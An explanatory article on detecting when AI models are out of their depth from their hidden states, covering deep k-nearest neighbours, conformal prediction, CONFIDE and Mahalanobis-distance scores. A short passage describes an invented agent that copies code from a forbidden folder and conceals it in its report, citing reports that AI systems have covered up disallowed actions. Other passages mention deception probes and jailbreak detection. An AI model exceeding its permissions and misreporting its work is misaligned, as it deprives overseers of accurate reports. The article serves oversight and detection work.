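# Using agreement among internal representations to detect when a model is out of its depth

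## Hidden states and four ways to be out of one's depth

A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit the examples well. Such networks label images, write text and, as AI agents, carry out tasks such as editing software with little supervision. They also produce an answer for nearly any input, even one unlike anything in their training. Some detectors look for signs of trouble in the vectors that a network computes on the way to its answer. They compare these vectors with vectors from training, with each other, or with examples that people have labelled. The hope is that an agent equipped with such a detector will stop and call a person when it is out of its depth.

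### From input to hidden state

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, write a network with $l$ layers as a chain of functions, in which each layer works on the output of the one before:

$$f(x) = f_{l-1}(\dots f_1(f_0(x)) \dots)$$

A typical layer multiplies its input by its weights and applies a simple non-linear step, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The resulting vector is a hidden state, also called an activation or internal representation. In an image classifier, early layers tend to respond to shapes and colours, and later ones to parts of objects. The last layer turns the final hidden state into one score per label.

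A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. In every layer, an operation called attention adds information from the surrounding text, so the vector for "bank" is different after "river" than after "savings". A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state, and it can contain thousands of numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) points out that these raw lists of numbers are opaque to human readers. But a detector can use their geometry, meaning which vectors are close together and which are far apart.

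Training tends to give similar inputs nearby vectors. A classifier's last layer can only separate classes with straight boundaries, so the earlier layers have to put inputs that need the same output close together and move the others away. Something similar happens in language models. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, fed 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations to four models and compared the hidden states at the last token. Translations were closer together than mismatched sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. In arithmetic, "5+3" was closer to "two plus six" than to expressions with a different value. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) describes the same middle-layer pattern for other models and language pairs.

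But nearness reflects what was useful in training, which can differ from what a person would call similarity. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' vectors overlapped heavily with the cats' because the training task hadn't required the features that distinguish cats from dogs.

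### Why the output probability is a poor warning

The obvious alarm is the network's own confidence. A classifier turns its label scores $z_j$ into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

These probabilities add up to one over the labels the network knows, so a cat-or-dog classifier shown a picture of an airplane must divide 100% between cat and dog. Li and colleagues note that the split can be very lopsided if the airplane happens to have some feature that separates cats from dogs.

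Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved an extreme version of this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Their theorem covers networks whose non-linear step is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and computes a linear function inside each. If almost any input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually stays in a single region. There the label scores change linearly at different rates, so the gap between the top score and the others grows without limit and the top probability tends to 1. The theorem needs only a mild condition on the weights, but it also needs unbounded inputs, so it does not apply directly to photographs, whose pixel values have a maximum.

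In practice, low confidence does carry some information about how unfamiliar an input is. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs drift away from the training data, predictions often move towards a constant, roughly the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. But low confidence still misses many unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models with alarms based on the output scores, set so that 95% of ordinary images passed. On average, more than 60% of the foreign images also passed.

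A language model can also state its confidence in words, but it tends to overstate it. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that 11 models claimed 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. Their overconfidence grew with difficulty, and on the easiest tests they were underconfident. A stronger model did no better at the edge of its ability. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling. Its average forecast was 62% across the 87 conjectures that survived an audit, but it settled only nine of them (10%).

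Lindsey's team at the AI company Anthropic found that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). A monitor that reads only the text then sees less of the reasoning, which is another reason to look inside the model, and one that doesn't depend on probabilities.

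### Four conditions under one phrase

"Out of its depth" can mean that the input is novel, that the answer is likely wrong, that the model is deceiving someone, or that the stakes are high. People who build detectors sometimes confuse these, so it helps to consider them separately.

A network trained on handwritten digits is given a typed 7 and classifies it correctly. The only problem is that the input is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it comes from a different source or follows a different pattern than the reference set, the examples a detector compares new inputs with.

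Suppose someone asks a language model to guess, to within one year, the age at which a 25-year-old man will die. The question is familiar and official life tables bear directly on it, but even the best guess will usually be wrong. Michael and colleagues tested models on questions of this kind. At the one-year margin, the models' stated confidence was 34%, while the true chance of being right was just under 10%.

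An example of deception alone would be an agent that tidies up a hobbyist's script. The job is routine and the code is correct, but the agent copied part of it from a folder it was told to leave alone and doesn't mention this in its report. The example is invented, but Lindsey lists attempts to cover up disallowed actions among the things that Claude and other AI systems have done.

Finally, a nurse asks a hospital's AI assistant for the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller. The question is familiar, and the assistant answers honestly and correctly, but a wrong figure could have killed a patient.

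These conditions do occur together. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) describes a summariser trained on BBC articles that often returned "All images are copyrighted" when given articles from CNN, an error caused by the novelty of the input. But a detector built for one condition can be poor at detecting a related one. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, show several objects. These photographs are ordinary for the collection, but a classifier is rightly unsure which label to give them, so Li and colleagues found that scores based on uncertainty barely separated them from images from outside the collection. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) accordingly treats predicting whether an output is correct as a challenge beyond detecting novelty. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which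 methods tuned for OOD detection generally did poorly at detecting failures.

Part of the explanation is that errors have different sources. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025), a survey, separates aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data and remains however much the model is trained, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned. The age-at-death question is hard because of aleatoric uncertainty, whereas distance from the training data could at best hint at epistemic uncertainty. Distance is even less related to the stakes, which depend on what people do with the answer. The same painkiller question matters little in a pub quiz, for example. A detector can register the stakes only to the extent that the input reveals them.

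Novelty is hard to define for a model that has read much of the web. Hofmann and colleagues define an input $x$ as OOD when its probability under the reference distribution falls below a small cut-off, $p_{\text{ID}}(x) < \epsilon$. This definition is at least clear for a classifier trained on a fixed set of photographs. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) observes that large language models are trained on such broad text that the boundary between in-distribution and OOD inputs blurs. In practice, somebody has to choose a narrower reference set, such as an agent's ordinary coding sessions, and treat inputs unlike that set as novel.

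Li and colleagues also object to the definition, because a value that is rare under one source did not necessarily come from another. Suppose, following their set-up, that ordinary values cluster around 0 and foreign values around 2, both with a spread of 1. A reading of −3 is rarer among ordinary values than a reading of 2, but the 2 is far more likely to be foreign. No score can distinguish rare values from foreign ones without some information about what the foreign source looks like.

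### Three kinds of agreement

Detectors that read hidden states look for agreement in three different places.

Some methods compare an input's hidden-state vectors with those of training examples. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors finds the training inputs whose vectors lie closest and checks whether their labels support the network's answer. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a vector lies from the mean of the training vectors, scaled by their spread in each direction. Poor agreement with the training examples suggests that training included few similar inputs. Neither method needs examples of the failures it is meant to detect.

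A detector can also compare a network's layers on a single input, since the early and middle layers may point to one answer and the last layers to another. Papernot and McDaniel reason that when a network misclassifies a slightly altered image, some layer must have moved its representation out of the correct class. Some disagreement is normal, however. Wu and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies a network's final output step to hidden states from earlier layers. When Llama-3, a model trained mostly on English, processed Chinese text, its states from layer 17 onwards favoured the English version of the next word, and the Chinese word overtook it only around layer 31. A detector of this type has to allow for the usual amount of change between layers.

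Agreement can also be measured against labelled examples of a situation. Researchers collect hidden states from, say, honest and deceptive answers, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell them apart. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) counts probes among the tools that need either labelled examples or a dictionary of features. A probe recognises a known pattern, so it can flag a new hidden state that agrees with the labelled cases of deception even when the input is thoroughly familiar. It may miss a form of deception that looks different inside the network and that nobody has labelled.

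### From vectors to an alarm

Whichever comparison they use, the detectors follow roughly the same recipe.

1. Record hidden states, which requires access to the inside of the model and a choice of layers and tokens. Averaging over all the tokens is common but can erase the evidence. In a toy case from Hofmann and colleagues, ordinary texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while strange texts have tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0).
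2. Compute a score from them, such as a distance or a probe's output.
3. Calibrate the score on a calibration set, held-out examples that show which values are usual or how often a given value goes with trouble.
4. Set a threshold. A common choice lets 95% of ordinary held-out inputs pass.
5. Act when a score crosses it: refuse to answer, pause the agent, ask a doctor to check the diagnosis.

Recall and the false positive rate are two measures of how well a detector works. Suppose a detector scores eight cases and flags any that score above 6. The three troubled cases score 9, 7 and 4, and the five harmless ones score 8, 5, 3, 2 and 1. The detector flags two of the three troubled cases, so its recall is 67%. It also flags one of the five harmless cases, so its false positive rate is 20%. Lowering the threshold to 3.5 raises recall to 100% and the false positive rate to 40%.

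AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the probability that a random troubled case scores above a random harmless one, so it does not depend on the threshold. The example has 3 × 5 = 15 such pairs. The 9 is higher than all five harmless scores, the 7 is higher than four and the 4 is higher than three, so the AUROC is 12/15, or 0.8. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

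AUROC measures only ranking, so it can be fairly high even when the predicted probabilities are far off, and it can't be used to work out how many alarms will be false. ChatGPT's forecasts about its conjectures had an AUROC of 0.71. They were useless as probabilities but still a fair guide to which problems to try first. Khaitan and colleagues found four of the nine solved problems among the 17 that ChatGPT had rated at 75% or more.

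Kang and colleagues tested ways of spotting wrong answers from Llama-3 8B, and labels helped much more on trivia questions than on long biographies. On trivia, a probe trained with labels reached 0.85 on this measure, against 0.71 for a score computed from hidden states without labels. On biographies, the figures were 0.65 and 0.64.

For novelty, Hofmann and colleagues compared hidden states directly with output probabilities. They took a summariser trained on one news collection and mixed in documents from four other sources. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model finds its own output, had an average AUROC of 0.64, and on CNN and Daily Mail articles it fell to 0.42, worse than tossing a coin. Their own score, computed from the hidden states behind the same outputs, averaged 0.96. With 5% of ordinary documents setting off the alarm, perplexity caught 37% of the foreign ones and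 the hidden-state score 84%. (Papers in this field often count the ordinary inputs as the positives, so their "false positive rate at 95%" is the share of strange inputs that slip through, here 63% and 16%.)

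## Agreement with the nearest training examples

Deep k-Nearest Neighbors (DkNN), which Papernot and McDaniel proposed in March 2018, compares a classifier's answer with the labels of the most similar training examples at every layer. It works on any trained network without retraining. If many of those labels differ from the answer, the input may be ambiguous, or the network may be extrapolating from examples barely related to the input.

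### Counting the neighbours that disagree

To build the reference set for DkNN, Papernot and McDaniel run the training set through the network and store each example's label and its hidden state at every layer. DkNN then processes a new input $x$ in five steps.

1. Record the hidden state of $x$ at each of the $l$ layers.
2. At each layer $\lambda$, find the $k$ training examples whose hidden states point in the most similar direction, and list their labels. Call this list $\Omega_\lambda$.
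3. For each candidate label $j$, count the neighbours, over all layers, that have a different label. This count is the nonconformity of $x$ with $j$:

$$\alpha(x,j) = \sum_{\lambda=1}^{l} \left|\{i \in \Omega_\lambda : i \neq j\}\right|$$

4. Convert the count to an empirical p-value. Even ordinary inputs have some neighbours with the wrong label, so a raw count is hard to interpret. DkNN therefore computes the same count for every example in a calibration set, using its true label. If $A$ is the collection of these counts, the p-value of label $j$ is the share of calibration examples that fit at least as badly:

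$$p_j(x) = \frac{\left|\{\alpha \in A : \alpha \geq \alpha(x,j)\}\right|}{|A|}$$

5. Read off the results. The prediction is the label with the largest p-value, and its credibility is that p-value. The confidence is 1 minus the second-largest p-value.

Suppose a digit classifier has three layers, and DkNN looks up five neighbours at each for a smudged digit.

| Layer | Labels of the neighbours | Disagree with 8 | Disagree with 3 |
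|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 8 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 3, 3, 3, 8, 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | | 7 | 8 |

Suppose also that 1 of 20 calibration examples has a nonconformity of at least 7, and none has 8 or more. The p-value is 1/20 = 0.05 for label 8 and 0 for label 3. None of the 15 neighbours has any other label, so every other label has a nonconformity of 15 and a p-value of 0. The prediction is therefore 8, with a credibility of 0.05 and a confidence of 1.

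Confidence and credibility differ so much here because confidence is high whenever the runner-up label (3) fits badly, whereas credibility is high only if the winning label (8) fits well. Both labels fit worse than almost everything in the calibration set, and 3 fits slightly worse than 8, so DkNN assigns no support to 3 and very little to 8. Papernot and McDaniel focused on credibility because they measured high confidence on most inputs, familiar or not.

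The same neighbours can give quite different credibility and confidence on a harder task. If 10 of the 20 calibration scores were at least 7 and 8 of them were at least 8, credibility would be 0.5 and confidence 0.6. The example also shows why DkNN uses every layer. All five neighbours at the last layer are 8s, so checking only that layer would have given no warning.

### The original tests

Papernot and McDaniel tested DkNN on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographed house numbers (SVHN) and 43 kinds of traffic sign (GTSRB). They used 75 neighbours per layer, with calibration sets of 750 images for the digits and house numbers and 850 for the signs. Using the neighbours to choose the label barely changed accuracy, which went from 99.2% to 99.1% on MNIST, from 90.6% to 90.9% on SVHN and from 93.4% to 93.6% on GTSRB.

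They then showed two of the networks images from outside their training data.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Average credibility | Average softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Letters A to J in computer fonts | 6% | 33% |
| MNIST | Digits rotated by 45° | 9% | 31% |
| SVHN | Animals and objects | 15% | 52% |
| SVHN | House numbers rotated by 45° | 18% | 33% |

Papernot and McDaniel summarise this as credibility below 10%, compared with 20–50% for the plain network. Only their MNIST results are that low, and they did not run this test on the traffic signs. Still, credibility was lower than the softmax probability in all four cases.

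How well credibility would work as an alarm also depends on how often ordinary images score low, which these averages don't show. On SVHN, many ordinary house numbers had low credibility and others had high credibility, while the softmax probability was almost always above 0.8. Some of this spread is useful, since hard images should score lower than easy ones. But an alarm based on credibility would also go off for some familiar images that are merely hard to read.

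When DkNN gave high credibility to a label that differed from the official one, the official label was often wrong or debatable, as with a handwritten 4 labeled as a 9.

Papernot and McDaniel hoped that credibility would also expose images altered to fool the network. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) reported in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* that it was unreliable against inputs made with knowledge of the detector.

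### What conformal prediction guarantees

The step from counts to p-values comes from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that works with any nonconformity score. Instead of a single label it returns a set of labels, which contains the true one with a chosen probability. Vellore and Jha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers*, give the usual form. It adds 1 to the top and bottom of the p-value, so that the new input counts as one of the examples, and keeps every label whose p-value exceeds an error rate $\varepsilon$:

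$$p(y) = \frac{\left|\{i : \alpha_i \geq \alpha(x,y)\}\right| + 1}{n + 1}, \qquad \Gamma^{\varepsilon}(x) = \{y : p(y) > \varepsilon\}$$

Here $n$ is the number of calibration examples and $\alpha_i$ are their scores. In the digit example, the correction changes the p-values to 2/21 for label 8 and 1/21 for label 3. Confidence therefore drops from 1, which 20 examples are too few to justify, to about 0.95.

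The guarantee is that the set contains the true label $Y$ with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$:

$$\Pr\left[Y \in \Gamma^{\varepsilon}(X)\right] \geq 1 - \varepsilon$$

The guarantee requires the calibration examples and the new input to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. If there are 19 calibration examples, the new input is equally likely to have the worst score of the 20, the second worst, and so on. If no scores are tied, its true label gets a p-value of 0.05 or less only when its score is the worst, which happens 5% of the time. This argument doesn't depend on how good the network or the score is, although a poor score gives larger prediction sets.

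Credibility is the largest p-value, so it can't be smaller than the p-value of the true label. An exchangeable input therefore has a credibility of 5% or less at most 5% of the time, which limits false alarms.

No such limit applies to missed cases. A novel input comes from a different source, so it is not exchangeable with the calibration set, and its score can rank anywhere. Low credibility is still evidence of novelty, because familiar inputs rarely receive it, but high credibility is not good evidence that an input is familiar. In Li and colleagues' experiment, for example, many of the dogs would probably have had cats as their nearest neighbours, and so would have been labelled "cat" with high credibility. The prediction sets also lose their guarantee on novel inputs, where users would most want it.

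An agent's work raises a further difficulty. Each step depends on earlier ones, so individual steps from old sessions are not exchangeable with steps from a new session, although whole sessions might be.

### CONFIDE and its coverage failures

Vellore and Jha adapted the neighbour method to language models and called it CONFIDE. They fine-tuned four versions of BERT and RoBERTa, older models that classify text rather than write it, on 11 standard tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another. The models had between 4 million and 355 million parameters.

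CONFIDE differs from DkNN in two main ways. It looks at a single layer, which saves a lot of computation but gives up the comparison across layers. And it uses distances instead of counts. For each candidate label $y$, the nonconformity is

$$A_k(x,y) = \frac{\text{average distance to the } k \text{ nearest examples with label } y}{\text{average distance to the } k \text{ nearest examples with other labels}}$$

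A value well below 1 means the input is much closer to examples with that label than to examples with any other label. The reference set contains only training examples that the model classified correctly. Vellore and Jha don't filter the calibration set this way, because doing so would break exchangeability.

The best layer varied by task and was often not the last one, so each task required its own search. Accuracy was usually close to that of the plain model or slightly above it, with some large exceptions. RoBERTa-base fell from 74.7% to 43.0% on MultiRC, a reading comprehension task. BERT-tiny rose from 58.6% to 69.0% on CoLA, the grammar task. That gain of 10.4 percentage points is well above the 4.09 that the paper's abstract reports as the largest for this model. It may not mean much, because most CoLA sentences are acceptable, and in the coverage tests with BERT-tiny, the prediction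 sets for unacceptable sentences never contained the correct label once the permitted error rate exceeded 25%.

The results on BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, are more worrying for anyone who wants to use credibility as an alarm. BERT-tiny wrongly answered "true" to 906 (73%) of the 1,237 questions whose answer was "false". Despite this high error rate, average credibility on those 1,237 questions was 0.576, only slightly below the 0.645 on questions whose answer was "true". Coverage over all questions looked almost right because good results on the "true" questions offset the bad results on the "false" ones.

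One remedy is to compare each candidate label only with calibration examples that have the same label. This narrowed the gap on BoolQ and CoLA but didn't close it. On CB, a task with about 250 training examples, RoBERTa-large's prediction sets contained the label "neutral" for fewer than half of the neutral cases at every error rate.

Vellore and Jha attribute the shortfall to failures of exchangeability, particularly where classes are imbalanced or the data drift. But imbalance alone doesn't break exchangeability, since calibration and test examples can be imbalanced in the same way. It can instead let a method meet its guarantee on average while missing it on the rarer label. A shortfall that remains after calibrating each label separately needs another cause, such as a difference between the calibration and test examples, or bad luck with a label that has few examples.

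### Neighbours as explanations

A neighbour method can also show which training examples support an answer. Papernot and McDaniel tried this on a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which a well-known image classifier labelled "basketball". Earlier researchers had used the photograph to argue that the classifier was biased by skin colour. Papernot and McDaniel retrieved the ten nearest training images within the predicted class and found seven black and three white basketball players, often with a similar ball in the air. When they cropped out the football, the prediction changed to "racket", and the nearest images showed white tennis players, mostly dressed in white on a green lawn.

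This suggests that the ball mattered as well as skin colour, and perhaps more. The neighbours alone couldn't have established that, because the search covered only basketball players, and the neighbours resembled the photograph in several ways at once. Removing the ball changed the answer, which is better evidence. Vellore and Jha similarly describe neighbours as a check on plausibility, "not a causal explanation".

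For text, neighbours are harder to interpret, since two passages may be close because they share a topic, a turn of phrase or a logical structure. They can still show a reviewer why a case needs attention, which a score alone would not. In one BoolQ case, CONFIDE's prediction set contained both answers, and credibility was 0.379. The average distances to examples with the same label and with the other label were nearly identical, at 0.16 to 0.17, and none of the retrieved questions was much like the new one.

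### When the output is free text

DkNN and CONFIDE need a fixed list of labels. A model that writes free-text answers has no such list, and two correct answers may share no words. Two methods from 2026 deal with this differently, and neither searches for neighbours.

Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, let the model create its own list. They sample between 10 and 50 answers to each question and group those with the same meaning, so that each group plays the part of a label. To score an answer $y$ to a question $x$, they apply the logit lens at every layer. At each layer $\ell$ they measure how improbable the answer looks without the question and how improbable it looks with it, and take the difference:

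$$I_\ell(x \to y) = H_\ell(y \mid \varnothing) - H_\ell(y \mid x)$$

Here $H_\ell$ is the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens. The method adds up the differences over all layers, rescales the totals and averages them within each group. A group's score gives equal weight to this average and to the share of samples that fall into the group. Ordinary conformal prediction then selects which groups to keep.

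The clearest gains came when the calibration and test questions were about different subjects. Wang and colleagues compared their score with a conformal method based on model outputs, using exam questions and five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their score reduced the share of answer sets without a correct answer from 14.4% to 11.9%, and the average set size from 2.17 answers to 1.80. This is a moderate improvement in robustness, and they do not claim that it restores the guarantee when the subject changes.

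The score has a weakness as a novelty detector. For each question, the rescaling gives the best-supported sample a value close to 1 and the worst a value of 0, regardless of how strong the support is overall. The internal half of the score can therefore rank the sampled answers but can't show when the model has poor support for all of them, which leaves only the spread of the samples for detecting that.

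Sampling also limits how low the error rate can go. If none of the sampled answers is correct for 60 of 500 calibration questions, no threshold can put a correct answer into the answer sets for those questions, so the method can't guarantee an error rate below about 12%. This minimum error rate is highest on the questions that are hardest for the model.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, replace the labels with a single mark for each answer, right or wrong. The model gives one answer with an uncertainty score, and says "I don't know" if the score is above a threshold $\tau$. Choosing $\tau$ from $n$ calibration questions fixes how often the model answers, to within $1/(n+1)$. If the intended answering rate is $1-\alpha$, the share of given answers that are correct has the bound

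$$\Pr[\text{correct} \mid \text{answered}] \geq \frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}} \cdot \frac{c}{n}$$

where $c$ is the number of calibration questions the model got right and $1-\beta$ is a lower bound on the share of correct answers that survive the threshold. For example, take a model that is right on 600 of 999 calibration questions and answers half of all questions. If at least 75% of its correct answers survive, the bound is about 90%.

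The result is uncertain because the derivation treats $c/n$ as the model's true accuracy when it is only an estimate. With 999 questions, an estimate of 60% could easily be off by 3 percentage points. It could be much further off for an agent that gets harder questions than those in the calibration set.

Xu and colleagues derive the uncertainty score from the part of each layer that researchers associate with stored facts. They measure how much this part contributes to the hidden state, how far it turns the vector, and whether the result points in the typical direction for right answers or for wrong ones. They then compute the Mahalanobis distances from these measurements to the distributions for right and wrong answers, and train a classifier on those distances and the model's own token probabilities.

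They tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on six datasets of questions about facts, science, arithmetic and common sense. On average, 75.0% of the answers the models gave were correct, more than with any competing score. For Gemma-3-4B, AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.86, compared with 0.53 to 0.71 for perplexity. The advantage was large on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions (0.86 against 0.60), and negligible on common-sense questions (0.72 against 0.71).

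Xu and colleagues call the right answers in-distribution and the wrong ones out-of-distribution, which conflates error with novelty. Their reference, calibration and test questions came from the same datasets. So the experiments show that hidden states can help predict errors on familiar kinds of question, but did not cover unfamiliar ones.

The method also requires marking answers as right or wrong. Xu and colleagues used one model to check answers for consistency with a reference answer and two GPT models to review apparent mistakes. This works for trivia, but it is much harder to mark an agent's decision to restructure a database, which may take weeks to prove right or wrong.

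### Storage and search

DkNN and CONFIDE must keep their reference sets while the detector runs. With $N$ reference examples and $d$ numbers per hidden state, Vellore and Jha put the storage at $O(dN)$, and the extra time per input is the same order because an exact search compares the input with every stored vector. For small models this takes little time. On a task with about 3,700 training examples, the whole test took 1.5 milliseconds per input with BERT-tiny and 3.1 with RoBERTa-base.

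Memory use grows quickly if the detector keeps a vector for every token. RoBERTa-large uses 1,024 numbers per token. At 4 bytes per number, storing one vector for each of the roughly 9,000 training examples in BoolQ takes about 37 megabytes, while storing vectors for all 512 token positions takes about 19 gigabytes. Vellore and Jha got slightly better results by keeping every token in the two comparisons they ran, but they ran out of GPU memory on some configurations of this kind.

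To estimate roughly what a larger model would need, suppose it has 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and hidden states of 8,192 numbers, stored at 2 bytes each, and that the reference set contains a million texts.

| What the detector stores | Size |
|---|---|
| One vector per text, one layer | 16 gigabytes |
| One vector per text, all 80 layers | 1.3 terabytes |
| 1,000 token vectors per text, all 80 layers | 1.3 petabytes |

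An exact search through one vector per text takes about 8 billion multiplications at one layer and 655 billion at all 80. The model uses roughly 70 billion to produce a single token. One search per reply or per action would therefore add little to the computation needed to run an agent, while a search at every layer for every token would multiply that computation by about ten.

Approximate search reduces the computation needed to find neighbours. Papernot and McDaniel used locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts vectors into buckets so that similar ones tend to land together, and then searched only the matching buckets. This sometimes misses a true neighbour. Xu and colleagues avoid the search by reducing their reference answers to a few averages and spreads. But their measure of each layer's contribution compares pairs of tokens, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's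 length, and an agent's session can be very long.

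## Distance from the training data

To save memory, many novelty detectors store only the mean and covariance of the reference vectors and measure how far a new vector lies from the mean, usually with the Mahalanobis distance. A million reference vectors of 8,192 numbers each take up 16 gigabytes, whereas their mean and covariance take up about 134 megabytes, however many texts the reference set contains.

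### Counting in units of spread

The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a hidden state $h$ is by its distance from the mean of the reference set, with each direction scaled by its own spread. The scaling is needed because hidden states contain thousands of numbers, and some vary far more than others. If $h$ were a single number, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in the reference set, the distance would be $|h-\mu|/\sigma$, the number of standard deviations from the mean.

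Suppose hidden states have two uncorrelated numbers with mean zero, and that the first has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally far from the mean on a ruler, but their Mahalanobis distances differ:

$$d(2,0)=\sqrt{\frac{2^2}{4}+\frac{0^2}{0.25}}=1, \qquad d(0,2)=\sqrt{\frac{0^2}{4}+\frac{2^2}{0.25}}=4$$

The first point is quite ordinary. The second is four standard deviations out.

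Correlated numbers require one more step. If two numbers usually rise and fall together, a vector in which one is high and the other low is unusual, even if each value is common on its own. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records such patterns. To fit the score, one averages over the $N$ reference vectors:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i h_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (h_i-\mu)(h_i-\mu)^\top$$

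Every covariance matrix has a set of perpendicular directions $u_1, \dots, u_D$, its eigenvectors, along which the reference vectors are uncorrelated. If $v_j$ is the variance along $u_j$, the calculation from the two-number example works again:

$$d^2(h) = \sum_{j=1}^{D} \frac{\left(u_j^\top (h-\mu)\right)^2}{v_j} = (h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)$$

When the reference vectors follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve in many dimensions, their density at $h$ is proportional to $e^{-d^2/2}$, so ranking inputs by distance $d$ also ranks them by rarity.

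### Too many dimensions, too few examples

The covariance is harder to estimate than the mean. For hidden states of 4,096 numbers, a common size in models with about 7 billion parameters, the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. With fewer reference vectors than dimensions, the reference vectors don't vary at all in some directions. The estimated variance in those directions is zero, and the distance formula divides by it. Any new vector, whether or not its input is familiar, will differ at least slightly from the mean in some of these directions.

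Even with enough examples to avoid variances of zero, the estimates of the smallest variances tend to be too low. In the example, if the estimate for the second number were 0.01 instead of 0.25, the point (0, 2) would appear to be 20 standard deviations from the mean instead of 4.

Shrinkage adds a constant to every variance, replacing $\Sigma$ with $\Sigma + \lambda I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. With $\lambda = 1$, the variances in the example become 5 and 1.25, and the two distances become 0.89 and 1.79. A tiny estimated variance can no longer make one direction dominate the score, but the score is also less sensitive to real anomalies. With a very large $\lambda$, the score ranks points by plain distance.

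Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps only the directions with the largest variances. This leaves fewer entries to estimate, but the distance then ignores any differences in the discarded directions. If PCA reduced the example to one dimension, it would keep the first number, and the point (0, 2) would have a distance of zero.

In practice people often combine dimension reduction with shrinkage. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers. The detector projects the model's hidden states to fewer dimensions and applies shrinkage before comparing their distances to harmless and harmful instructions.

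### One mean per class, at every layer

Four months after DkNN appeared, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied the Mahalanobis distance to image classifiers. A single mean suits a classifier badly because training pushes the classes apart, so the average of all cats and all trucks may lie in empty space between them. Lee and colleagues gave each class $c$ its own mean $\mu_c$, with one covariance shared by all classes, and scored an image by its nearest class:

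$$M(x) = \max_c \; -\left(f(x)-\mu_c\right)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \left(f(x)-\mu_c\right)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the hidden state, and a low $M$ means that the image is far from every class.

Their argument for Gaussian classes starts from the softmax formula. If each class is Gaussian and all classes share a covariance, the term $f^\top \Sigma^{-1} f$ is the same for every class and cancels from the class probabilities, leaving a linear score for each class, exactly as in a softmax layer. The converse doesn't hold, since a softmax layer can also separate classes with other distributions. So they tested the Gaussian assumption and found that assigning each image to the nearest class mean was about as accurate as using the network's own output.

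They then added two refinements. One computes $M$ at every layer and takes a weighted sum, because early layers were often better than the last one at detecting foreign images. The other alters each image very slightly in the direction that shortens its distance, which can widen the gap between familiar and foreign images. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested whether the score detected images of house numbers at a threshold that let 95% of CIFAR-10 photographs pass.

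| Score | House numbers caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 32% | 0.90 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 55% | 0.94 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer, altered images | 92% | 0.98 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 91% | 0.98 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers, altered images | 96% | 0.99 |

The plain distance clearly outperformed softmax, but most of the gain came from the refinements. Lee and colleagues chose the layer weights with logistic regression, which needs examples of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so the best versions are not purely novelty detectors. However, they report that performance held up when they tuned with training data alone. The test was also fairly easy, because house numbers are very different from animals and vehicles.

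### Repairs to the basic score

Some inputs are far from any reference set because they are odd in general, such as a page of garbled characters. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which Ren and colleagues proposed in 2021, subtracts the distance to a broad background collection:

$$d_{\text{rel}}(h) = d_{\text{task}}(h) - d_{\text{background}}(h)$$

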